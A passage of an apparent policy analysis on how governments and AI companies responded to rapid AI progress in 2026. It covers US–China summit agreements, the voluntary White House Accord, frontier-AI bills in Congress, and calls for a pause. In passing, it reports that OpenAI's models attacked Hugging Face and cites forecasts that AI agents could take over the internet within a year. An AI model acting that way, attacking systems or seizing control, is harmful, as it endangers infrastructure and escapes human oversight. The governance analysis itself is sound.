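In November, Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, also called for a pause. Mowshowitz recounts that in an interview with Patel, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Christiano said that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and that companies should stop until alignment and security were much better. No leading company had stopped by December 5. Anthropic's delay came closest, but research continued during it, and Amodei rejected a full pause when he announced the delay.

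### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi agreed at their late September summit in Washington to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from getting worse.

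A hotline can reduce the danger of a race without slowing it. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Soviet Union added more than a thousand intercontinental missiles over the next decade. If a Chinese AI system broke into American computers by accident, a quick explanation from Beijing might prevent retaliation, but both countries could keep training larger models.

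Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed that AI needed "minimum guardrails". Trump said they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulations that suppressed the technology. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for AI to remain under human control.

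The most specific result concerned military uses of AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Such an agreement could prevent a terrible accident, but it doesn't limit how quickly companies improve AI. Bessent said the new agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

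Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Tencent's managers expected such limits to delay their next model. This is therefore the policy from this period most likely to slow anyone's AI noticeably, but it isn't restraint, because the United States imposed it on a rival without slowing its own development. It could even encourage American companies to race, if they think it improves their chances of winning.

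Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes strong joint action difficult. Trump had said earlier in September that "whoever wins with AI wins."

### The White House Accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The one-page document calls for four layers of controls and audits, including outside evaluators and supervision by company boards, as Basu (2026) explains in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

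The signatories and the White House disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. Amodei called it a start, while David Sacks, who was advising Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility. On December 3, the White House gave the companies until the end of the month to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and Reuters reported that minimum standards for internal controls would follow by January 31, 2027. These dates make the promises easier to check, but the accord sets no limit on training, spending or automated research.

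Audits under the accord could slow a company indirectly. If an auditor found that the company couldn't secure its models, the board might postpone the next one. The accord would then have a measurable effect, such as a training run that started months late. But *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the whole arrangement as voluntary, so a board that disagreed with its auditor could go ahead with the next model anyway.

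### The bills before Congress

A law could force every American company to slow down at once, which would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of restraint. According to Transformer, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

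| Proposal | Most important difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating the speed of a takeoff. Requiring approval before release might be less effective than it seems, because a company can use an unreleased model for its own research. If the rule covered only public releases, AI could keep improving AI inside the laboratory while officials reviewed an older model. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous training runs and internal use as well.

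Amodei also supports three bills that would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. He argues that the United States can be careful if it slows China by other means. American companies could then be more willing to accept a speed limit, because they would have less reason to fear being overtaken. But *Qiushi* had just blamed export controls for destroying trust, and Lifland thinks a safe outcome probably requires a long international slowdown. Export controls could therefore give American companies more time to act with restraint while making the agreement such a slowdown would require harder to reach.

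None of the proposals is law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, which makes strong legislation more likely. They will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto, and only one Republican has backed the SAFE AI draft.

### Incidents, forecasts and public pressure

In most of these cases, a dangerous incident or a sudden improvement in AI came shortly before the reaction. The table gives the most likely trigger for each step, judged from its timing and what the people involved said.

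| Step | Strongest commitment so far | Likeliest trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | None | Release of GPT-4 |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | None | Forecasts of superintelligence |
| Anthropic's measures, 2026 | The company's own rules | Faster progress and OpenAI's July incident |
| Washington summit | A dialogue and an incident channel | Incidents and warnings from executives |
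| White House Accord | Voluntary audits with deadlines | A run of safety failures |
| Christiano's call for a pause | None | METR's assessment and his own forecast |
| Shenzhen guardrails | Human involvement in military decisions | Earlier talks and shared military risk |
| Bills in Congress | None until one passes | Incidents and public pressure |

In September, Amodei gave as his reasons that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He didn't credit *Situational Awareness* or *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* had been public for seventeen months by then, and no leading company had slowed down in response, but his essay appeared about two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

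But the attack did little damage. Amodei was frightened because he thought that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. That forecast assumes that capabilities will grow quickly while alignment stays poor. Someone who expected slow progress could have treated the same incident as an ordinary security failure. Years of warnings about misaligned AI may therefore have affected how company leaders interpreted the incident, even if no particular forecast made them act.

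The effect of public pressure is harder to separate from other influences. Coxon's resignation and the workers' petition came just before Amodei's essay, but Coxon and the workers were reacting to some of the same events as Amodei. The midterm elections gave Congress a new reason to regulate AI, though voters were also worried about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. A law that passed because of those concerns might still slow a takeoff, but we could not infer from it whether takeoff forecasts had frightened anyone.

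Restraint that depends on incidents may also come too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. Lifland and his colleagues think AI will probably be able to replace a company's whole research staff during 2027. To have the rules in place by the start of that year, Congress would have had to pass them by mid-2025, a year before the incident that alarmed so many people, with little to go on except forecasts.
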